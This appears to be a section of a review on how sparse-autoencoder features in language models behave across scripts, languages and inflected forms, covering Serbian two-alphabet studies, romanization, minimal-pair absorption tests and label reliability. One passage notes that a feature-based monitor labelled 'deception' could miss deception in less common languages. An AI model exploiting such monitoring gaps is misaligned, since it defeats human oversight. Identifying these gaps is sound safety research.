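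Anyone counting features specific to one version would also need to know how many appear by chance. *ChronoLens* (2026) controls for this in crosscoders, which are SAEs that learn one dictionary for several models or kinds of text at once. It trains a second crosscoder on the same data with no systematic difference between the conditions, and treats a difference as real only if the main crosscoder has at least twice as many condition-specific features as the control.

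A missing plural feature would still need an explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, lists four possible causes when a search for a grammatical feature fails: where in the model the researchers looked, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data, and how the encoder assigns strengths. Training the SAEs at several layers, repeating the search with a different encoder, and running a linear probe on the same activations would help distinguish these causes.

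## Do features change when the same text is written in another script or reworded?

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison than any pair of languages, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing any words or endings. If the same sentence activates different features in the two alphabets, the difference must come from the spelling or from how the tokenizer splits it.

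### One sentence in two alphabets

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, prepared 30 sets of three short sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each set is written in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models and applied published SAEs with 65,536 features to the last token of each sentence. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the active features, by model size.

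| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase, both Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Latin original and Cyrillic paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

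If two sentences activate equally many features, an overlap of *J* means they share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of them. The average overlap of 0.58 across alphabets therefore corresponds to sharing 73 per cent of features, compared with 44 per cent for unrelated sentences.

Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the features less than rewording the text does. This is true of the three larger models, but in the smallest one rewording disturbs them less, and in the one-billion-parameter model the two changes have similar effects.

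The trend with model size is more convincing. As models get larger, overlap across alphabets rises from 0.50 to 0.65 while overlap between unrelated sentences halves, so the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.44. In the smallest model, most of the overlap across alphabets is unrelated to the sentence's meaning. Tokenization doesn't seem to explain the results, since the two versions of a sentence differ by only one or two tokens on average, and this difference barely correlates with the overlap.

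### Romanized text

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They took translated sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and converted the non-Latin scripts to Latin letters with a standard program. They used LAPE, the entropy score described in the previous section, to select neurons and SAE features that are active mostly for one language or a few. They did this separately for native and romanized text and compared the two sets.

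In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was usually below 0.3 for both neurons and features. Only Spanish, which already uses Latin letters, had a higher overlap. The romanized sets shared almost nothing with the English ones, so the model wasn't simply processing romanized Hindi as English. Even removing the accents from the romanized text changed most of the set.

Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the feature sets much less. The overlap between the sets for normal and shuffled text was about 0.60, and it often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and several other languages. In larger models, the sets for native and romanized text still overlapped little, with averages of about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B.

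A model that couldn't read romanized text would also give a low overlap, so Verma and colleagues had the models translate it into English and scored the results by their similarity to a reference translation. Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 on romanized Russian, close to its 0.75 on Cyrillic. This test answers the objection well for Russian, but poorly for Hindi, where the score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and not at all for Japanese, where it fell from 0.67 to 0.14.

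### What the selected units do

Verma and colleagues also tested whether the selected units reflect more than spelling. They used each unit's average activity in each language to predict that language's family, syntax and sound system. The units selected for both native and romanized text gave the best predictions. A language's family was predictable from the early layers, while its sound system became predictable mainly in the deepest ones.

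These results call for some caution because each prediction is fitted to few languages and the scores are the best within each group of properties, which favours chance matches. The baseline is the pool of all selected units, not a chance level. The properties also describe whole languages, so a unit could be more active in languages that have a dative case without responding to datives.

In their causal tests, they changed groups of neurons (not SAE features) and measured the effect on perplexity. They replaced each neuron's activity with its average in the other language (English or Hindi) for the groups based on romanization, and set it to zero for the groups based on shuffling. The table gives perplexity in Llama 3.2 1B as a multiple of its normal value.

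| Neurons changed | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for both native and romanized text | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Selected for native text only | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Selected for both normal and shuffled text | 1.12 | 2.79 |
| Selected for normal text only | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The model often switched to fluent English, which it predicts more easily, so the 0.31 doesn't mean that it got better at Hindi. In Llama 3 8B, the same edit made Hindi perplexity 7.7 times as high. Setting the shuffle-resistant neurons to zero made the model begin Hindi words in Devanagari, the native script, and continue them in Latin letters.

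Verma and colleagues conclude in the main text that generation depends most on units that survive changes to the surface of the text. The shuffling results fit this, but the romanization results don't, since the neurons that survived romanization hardly mattered. In their appendix, they suggest that the neurons tied to script matter most. This fits both results, because those neurons survive shuffling, which doesn't change the script. Gemma 2 2B is a partial exception, because replacing the neurons common to native and romanized Hindi more than doubled its perplexity.

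### Why the results differ

The studies probably disagree mostly because they count different features. Karne counts every active feature. Verma and colleagues count only those that pass the LAPE filter, which discards features for particular words and topics, the features most likely to survive a change of script.

Both results can be true of the same dictionary. Suppose a Hindi token activates 50 features, 5 of which mark the text as Hindi. Romanizing the text replaces all 5 markers and 8 of the other 45 features. The two versions then share 37 of 63 distinct features, an overlap of 0.59, which is about the same as Karne's average, while the overlap of the markers is zero.

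The feature descriptions that Andrylie and colleagues collected with the same filter support this explanation. In these descriptions, the Bulgarian features in the earliest layers respond to things such as single Cyrillic letters and common suffixes. Such features can't be expected to respond to Latin text.

The selection also depends on the other languages in the comparison. In native text, script alone separates Hindi from Urdu. Once both are in Latin letters, they look very similar, so a feature could drop out of the Hindi set even if its response to Hindi stayed the same. The English results show that something like this happens, at least for neurons. English text is already in Latin letters, so only the other languages change between the two runs, yet the causal tests include a group of English neurons selected only in the native run.

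Other differences may contribute:

- **Natural and artificial spelling.** Serbian speakers use both alphabets, but few people write Hindi the way the conversion program does. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since shuffled sentences are unnatural too and kept an overlap of 0.60. They do at least consist of familiar words.
- **Models.** In a later, larger study of Serbian, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found an overlap of 0.48 across scripts in Llama 3.1 8B, lower than the 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B but still well above the 0.25 for LAPE-selected units in Llama 3 8B. The choice of model therefore accounts for part of the gap at most.
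- **Place in the model.** Karne's SAEs read the residual stream, while those in the romanization study read the feedforward layers, where content from earlier layers may no longer be visible. This could lower the overlap, but neither study tests it.
- **Tokens.** Karne uses only the last token, after the model has read the whole sentence. LAPE counts activity on every token, including those where the model has seen only a fragment of a word. That should make LAPE more sensitive to spelling.

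Computing both measures on the same activations for Serbian would show how much the choice of features matters.

Experiments without SAEs also suggest that models don't handle each script in a separate space. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) gave models a word to translate and replaced its activations with those of a different word, which can make the model translate the different word instead. They compared replacements from native-script and romanized text and concluded that models encode a word's meaning similarly in both.

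In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) changed the script in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for Hindi in its native script from the average for romanized Hindi, and scaled the difference to length 1. Adding a multiple of this direction made the model answer in Latin letters while largely keeping the meaning. Subtracting it made the model answer in the native script, and worked more reliably. A linear probe could barely distinguish the two scripts in early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones. The model seems to represent script with one direction and content with directions that both scripts share.

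### Changing the script and changing the inflection

Changing a sentence's script doesn't change its meaning or grammar, so a dictionary that ignored spelling would have an overlap of 1. Inflected forms such as *kitap* ('book') and *kitaplar* ('books') do differ in meaning. Even a perfect factored code should respond to them differently, so a difference in their features is not by itself evidence of splitting.

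The size of the difference doesn't help much in detecting splitting either. Suppose *kitap* activates 50 features. Under a factored code, *kitaplar* activates the same 50 and a plural feature, for an overlap of 50/51, or 0.98. If a whole-form feature for *kitaplar* replaces the *kitap* feature, the two words share 49 features out of 51, or 0.96. Rewording a sentence lowered the overlap to about 0.54 in Karne's data, so a gap of 0.02 would be too small to notice. Researchers have to look at which features change.

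The Serbian results don't settle the matter, even indirectly. Serbian nouns have seven cases, and a sentence has the same endings in both alphabets, but nobody has checked whether the features shared by the two versions include any for case or number. About a quarter of the features change with the alphabet, and all the features for endings could be among them. Paraphrases don't help either, because they are meant to preserve meaning. The later study's instructions for paraphrasing even forbid changes of tense.

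Serbian's two alphabets could still be useful for studying inflection. A feature that seems to represent a case may only be responding to a string of letters, as with the Turkish ending *-dan*. In Serbian, researchers can check this by writing the same word in both alphabets. A feature that is active on both *knjigama* and *књигама*, the same plural form of 'book', is unlikely to be responding to letters alone.

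### A minimal-pair test

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in only one respect. To test for splitting, researchers need at least two pairs, so that they can compare the plural's effect on one noun with its effect on another. For example, the Serbian sentence *Došla je sa …* ('She came with …') can end with *knjigom* ('a book'), *knjigama* ('books'), *sveskom* ('a notebook') or *sveskama* ('notebooks'). The words before the noun are the same each time, so any difference at the noun comes from the noun itself.

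If *f* is a feature's strength at the last token of the noun, the interaction

$$I = f(\text{knjigama}) - f(\text{knjigom}) - f(\text{sveskama}) + f(\text{sveskom})$$

is the effect of the plural on 'book' minus its effect on 'notebook'. In the table, 1 means that the feature is active and 0 that it is off.

| Feature | *knjigom* | *knjigama* | *sveskom* | *sveskama* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
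| 'Book' | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole-form *knjigama* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 'Book', with a gap at *knjigama* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Plural, with a gap at *knjigama* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The plural feature differs between singular and plural, as expected, but its interaction is zero. Only whole-form features and gaps have nonzero interactions. If absorption occurs at *knjigama*, a feature should have a positive interaction and at least one other should have a negative interaction.

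Four forms are too few to identify every feature, however. A 'book' feature with a gap at *knjigama* looks the same as a whole-form feature for *knjigom*. To tell them apart, researchers need more forms of each noun, such as *knjiga* and *knjigu*, and more nouns. They also need plurals in other cases. The ending *-ama* marks case as well as number, so a feature for "plural instrumental" (the case used here after 'with') would look like a plural feature in this sentence.

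We can apply the same sum to the activation vectors. If the result is close to zero for the vectors but not for the features, the model represents number the same way for both nouns, and the interaction comes from the dictionary. If the vectors also show a large interaction, the model may store *knjigama* partly as a unit.

Turkish can help separate a noun's form from its meaning. A Turkish noun stays singular after a number, so "two books" is *iki kitap*, even though the plural of *kitap* is *kitaplar*. A feature for plural meaning should be active on both *kitaplar* and the *kitap* in *iki kitap*, while a feature for the plural ending *-lar* should be active only on *kitaplar*.

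### How much change is normal?

Features also fail to activate for reasons unrelated to inflection. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new text resembling the examples that activate a feature. Many interpretable features often failed to activate on the new text, and the average activation rate fell as dictionaries got wider. A 'book' feature that fails to activate on *knjigama* might therefore fail just as often on *knjigom* in a new sentence.

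Rewording a text can change which features are active, partly because TopK SAEs limit how many can be active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature stayed active when they reworded the text. For features active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of the data, the rate fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as they raised the limit from 32 to 128. The SAE's width made little difference. At the highest limit, many features are almost as weak as the weakest one kept, so a small change in wording can make them inactive. This happened 94 per cent of the time for features closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest above it.

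This complicates the earlier suggestion to allow more active features for languages with long words, because a higher limit may also make an SAE's rarer features less reliable. In a minimal-pair test, recording how far each feature is above or below the cutoff would help, because a feature that just misses the cutoff isn't good evidence of absorption.

The sentence around the noun should stay the same within each pair. In all 27 SAEs that Mei and Ma (2026) tested in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, adding irrelevant context or formatting to a prompt caused larger recurring changes than small edits to punctuation or words. Their rule for selecting features would also suit this test. They keep a feature only if it changes in the same direction in at least four of five variants, then check it on new variants. The selected features changed in the expected direction 95 per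 cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for features chosen at random from the same candidates.

With these precautions, the quantity to report for a lexeme feature is its extra miss rate:

$$P(\text{off} \mid \text{another form}) - P(\text{off} \mid \text{same form, new sentence})$$

Suppose researchers find a 'book' feature using sentences with *knjigom*. In new sentences, the feature is inactive on 30 per cent of the occurrences of *knjigom* and 35 per cent of those of the plural *knjigama*. Only the difference of 5 percentage points could be due to inflection, but someone who tested only *knjigama* would see just the 35 per cent.

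## Are the dictionaries and their labels tied to English?

Suppose a feature labelled "plural nouns" is active on "books" but not on *kitaplar* ('books'). Inflection is only one possible cause. The model may have been trained on too little Turkish to represent its plurals well. The SAE may have been trained on English text, where *kitaplar* almost never appears. Or the feature may respond to something narrower than plurals, which nobody noticed because the label was based only on English examples. The first problem calls for training the model on more Turkish, the second for training the SAE on more Turkish, and the third for a better label.

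Many of the results so far depend on English in at least one of three ways. Llama 3 was trained mainly on English text, Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text, and the standard absorption test uses only English words.

### English dictionaries on other languages

Brinkmann and colleagues checked how well their SAE for Llama-3-8B copes with other languages. They ran the model on web text in nine languages, replaced its middle-layer activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token. The score is

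$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

where *L*<sub>normal</sub> is the model's usual prediction error, *L*<sub>SAE</sub> its error with the reconstructions, and *L*<sub>zero</sub> its error when the activations are set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
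| Indonesian | 0.92 |
| German | 0.90 |
| Dutch | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

An SAE trained mostly on English text works tolerably well on Turkish, but the shortfall is about twice as large as in English (15 per cent against 7). Of the seven languages written in Latin letters, Finnish and Turkish have the lowest scores and by far the most inflection. Chinese has almost no inflection and scores lower still, so something else must matter too, most likely the amount of text in each language that the SAE or the model was trained on.

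The scale also differs between languages. Suppose that zeroing the activations gives an error of 12 in two languages, and that the model's normal error is 2 in one and 4 in the other. If the reconstructions add 1 to both, the scores are 0.90 and 0.875, although the harm is the same. This could explain part of the gap between English and Turkish.

A high score wouldn't rule out splitting in any case, because whole-form features can rebuild activations just as accurately.

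### Training a dictionary on 21 languages

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, compared English and multilingual training. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on equal amounts of Wikipedia text from each of 21 languages, including Turkish, Polish and Russian. They kept everything else the same. They selected 2.1 billion tokens for each set, but their training settings come to only about 123 million per SAE, or roughly 6 million for each language in the multilingual set.

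They tested the SAEs by steering. To steer towards German, for example, they took the average feature strengths on German text, subtracted the average on the other languages, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing. The prompt asked the model to translate an English sentence into one language, while the steering pushed it towards another. The table gives the share of outputs in the steered language and the score from COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, at the layers the researchers recommend.

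| Model and layer | Steered language, English SAE | Steered language, 21-language SAE | COMET, English SAE | COMET, 21-language SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 14 | 52% | 54% | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 23 | 22% | 24% | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 13 | 62% | 58% | 60.4 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 61% | 57% | 71.6 | 73.3 |

Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that multilingual SAEs consistently do better than English ones, both in translation quality and in producing the intended language. Their figures support this for translation quality, although the gain at the best layer for Gemma is only 0.4 points. For Llama, however, the English SAEs were better at producing the intended language. The English SAEs did surprisingly well given that they were trained on hardly any text in the languages they were used to steer towards.

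English-heavy training text can't be the main reason that Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for the same Llama model, produced the intended language in at most 2.4 per cent of translations. The researchers partly blame that text, but their own SAEs trained only on English reached 62 per cent. The design of Llama Scope or an unsuitable steering strength seems a more likely cause.

The evidence about features shared between languages is thinner. Al Ghussin and colleagues calculated how strongly the 21 steering directions correlate with one another. Their score for shared structure is the fraction of the variation that lies along a single common direction, and their score for separation between languages is 1 minus that fraction. They conclude that multilingual training gives both richer shared structure and cleaner language-specific signals, but a dictionary can't gain on both scores at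 the same layer because they always add to 1. They also don't count how many features are active in several languages, so their results don't show whether multilingual training makes a plural feature more general.

Adding Turkish text to the training data might even make an SAE's plural feature less general. Only common forms are likely to get whole-form features, so an English-only SAE has almost no chance of learning one that could absorb its plural feature on *kitaplar*. Adding Turkish text should improve the reconstruction of Turkish, but it also makes it possible for the SAE to learn features for common Turkish forms. With 6 million Turkish tokens the chance is still small, because a form that makes up one token in 50,000 would appear only about 120 times. With a few billion tokens, absorption could become a problem. This is an inference from the training loss, but Al Ghussin and colleagues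 have released both sets of SAEs, so someone could run the treebank test on Turkish and Polish plurals and compare the gaps.

### Which features survive a change of language?

The labels on features raise a separate problem, which Karne examined in the larger of the two Serbian studies. It uses 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, ten times as many as the smaller study. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Each version is paired with a paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence of similar length. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, correcting 4 per cent in English, 9 per cent in Russian and 29 per cent in Serbian.

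Karne ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B and compared the active features at the last token, using published SAEs with 16,384 features at every layer. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap. The last column converts it into the share of one sentence's active features that the other also activates, assuming both activate the same number.

| What differs | Sentences compared | Overlap | Features in common |
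|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation share more than half of their features, far more than two unrelated sentences do. The overlap is highest in the lower-middle layers, where it reaches 0.57. Many features therefore correspond to meaning across languages. The figure of 0.50 for a change of language is probably somewhat high, because Serbian and Russian are closely related.

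The ordering was the same with SAEs of 262,000 features, but the overlaps were all lower. Karne attributes this to fewer features being active in the wider dictionary. We would also expect lower overlaps if wider dictionaries have more features for particular languages or word forms, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from this comparison.

### Where the labels fail

Dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels from each feature's strongest examples. Karne took such labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, at four of the model's 62 layers. The test used only features whose labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions", and that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which one of these features was inactive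 on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate in Serbian is about four times the rate in English. Serbian sentences written in Cyrillic have 1.35 times as many misses as the same sentences in Latin script. The two scripts are indistinguishable at layer 16 but diverge in deeper layers. For instance, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The label does not indicate this gap. Karne points out that someone monitoring a model with a feature labelled "deception" could miss deception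 in a less common language.

The fourfold figure needs two qualifications. The first is that the features had to be active in English and Russian to be chosen, which gives those languages an advantage over Serbian. Features chosen for being active in Serbian might miss English sentences more often than Serbian ones. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is safer, because neither script was used to select the features.

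The second is that many misses may not be failures to detect the labelled concept. Karne examined 60 Serbian misses by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92 per cent of cases, but the missed sentence contained the concept in only 58 per cent. In the others, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label didn't mention, so the label was incomplete even in English.

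A detector trained on examples in the target language can avoid some of these problems. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) tests classifiers that use SAE features to detect toxic text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. Classifiers trained in the language they were tested on did best, and those transferred from English did moderately worse.

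An inactive feature may also have an effect if a researcher switches it on. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, looked for features that were prominent when a model solved a problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in another language. Strengthening these features raised Gemma-2-9B's score on 311 maths problems in Korean from 49.2 to 52.4 per cent, a gain of about ten problems, while strengthening random features lowered it. In Vietnamese, the score rose from 48.2 to 51.8 per cent, but strengthening random features raised it slightly more. These results are modest evidence that English reasoning features help in other languages.

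### Inflection or scarce text?

Features miss sentences more often in Russian and Serbian, which are both richly inflected, than in English. Karne's design can't separate the effect of inflection from that of a shortage of text. Miss rates rise from English to Russian to Serbian, and the languages' shares of web pages fall in the same order. English accounts for 40 to 45 per cent of pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent. Serbian speakers also use Latin letters more than Cyrillic online.

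The gap between the Serbian scripts can't come from inflection, since both versions have the same endings. At layer 53 it is 9 percentage points, as large as the gap between English and Russian. Tokenization may contribute, because the model's tokenizer splits Serbian into 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin, compared with 1.2 for English. Karne found that the difference in token counts explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but didn't repeat this analysis for the miss rates.

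English and Russian are the fairest pair for judging the effect of inflection, because both were used to choose the features and each was then tested on a rewording. Their miss rates are close at layer 16, but at layer 53 the Russian rate is twice the English rate. Inflection could explain the difference, but so could the amount of text in each language or larger differences in wording between the Russian versions. Adding Afrikaans would help separate inflection from the amount of text, because it has little inflection and much less text than Russian. If its miss rate were as high as Serbian's, lack of text would be the better explanation. A low rate would point towards inflection, although Afrikaans's similarity to Dutch and English might also lower the rate.

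Absorption by whole-form features doesn't fit the results well. It should cause the most misses in languages that are common in the SAE's training text, because only common forms get their own features. If that text has roughly the same mix of languages as the web, misses are instead more common in languages that are rarer in that text. But Karne didn't check which features were active in place of the missing ones. The test also uses only the last token of a sentence, usually a full stop, so it can't show whether a feature responds to one form of a noun and not another.

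### Do multilingual models work through English?

Better training text and better labels for the SAE would help less if the model itself converted every language into English. The modern debate began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2 with the logit lens. This method takes an activation from the middle of a model and applies the matrix that normally turns the final activation into next-token probabilities. In Llama 2's middle layers, English words were often more probable than words in the language the model was about to write, even when the task didn't involve English.

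*LinguaMap* (2026) cites several later studies that reached similar conclusions about other models. The language a model mainly uses internally seems to depend on its training data. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) describes work on models that researchers had adapted to new languages. These models still formed their predictions in the original model's main language until the final layers.

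The measuring method also matters a great deal. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same activations, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which first adjusts the activation to resemble one from the final layer. The third works without using words. It treats each language's activations at a given layer as a cloud of points and identifies the cloud that a new activation most resembles.

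The logit lens gave English far more weight than the other two methods did. For Llama 3.1, it still strongly favoured English in layers where the clouds already favoured the language of the task. For Apertus, a more multilingual model, the nearest cloud sometimes belonged to the wrong language, but almost never to English. In both models for which the researchers had earlier versions, the logit lens and the clouds rarely agreed on the main language at any stage of training.

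Each method is probably biased. The logit lens applies the output matrix to activations that aren't in their final form, and English words may just be the nearest match. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer, so it may show the output language too early. The clouds come from text in a known input language, so they may mostly detect that language. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that no method reveals a single internal language and that they can't tell which comes closest. All three methods show differences between models, however, and even the logit lens shows less English in models with more multilingual training.

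Changing the activations and watching the output avoids some of these difficulties. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. Their main model was a 34-layer Gemma 3 with four billion parameters.

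Copying the layer 15 activation from a good run that translated into English made the output 8 points more similar to the correct English translation. At layer 16 the gain was 28.5 points, and the output usually switched to English. An activation from a different sentence worked equally well, so the activation at this layer carried the choice of English but nothing about the content. Content began to transfer at layer 17. In a reading test with four possible answers, copying from the same question gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17, while copying from another question left accuracy near chance. The choice between languages other than English took effect only at about layer 24. Two other models showed the same order.

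These results suggest that English is the default output language and that the model represents this default separately from the content. This is a weaker claim than that the model thinks in English words. It is compatible with the view of Brinkmann and colleagues that the model uses concepts shared across languages, which they expect to be biased towards English. But the experiment changed only one token position, so it can't rule out English-like processing elsewhere in the prompt.

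Qian and Scherrer also looked for the switch to English in published SAEs. Adding a single direction to the activation caused the switch, but no set of SAE features reproduced it. Later in the model, SAE features clearly distinguished related output languages, yet changing them at the last token didn't change the language of the output. The same could be true of grammar. A dictionary may lack a feature for the Turkish locative (the case of *-da*, 'in') even if the model has a direction for it and uses it.

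Some models also use English in the text they write. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes agents that translate a task into English before planning and then answer it. When told to reason in the task's own language, the agents complied less than 1 per cent of the time. A model could behave this way whatever its internal representations look like, so this is evidence only about the text that agents write.

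For inflection, the main question is whether the middle layers keep distinctions that English words don't express. Turkish *geldi* means 'came', while *gelmiş* means 'came, apparently', for something the speaker didn't witness. If a model reduced both to 'came', an SAE couldn't learn a feature for the difference. English marks number and tense, so an English bias should do little harm to features for those values, which are the ones most steering experiments have tested. Case, possession and the difference between *geldi* and *gelmiş* would be harder tests.
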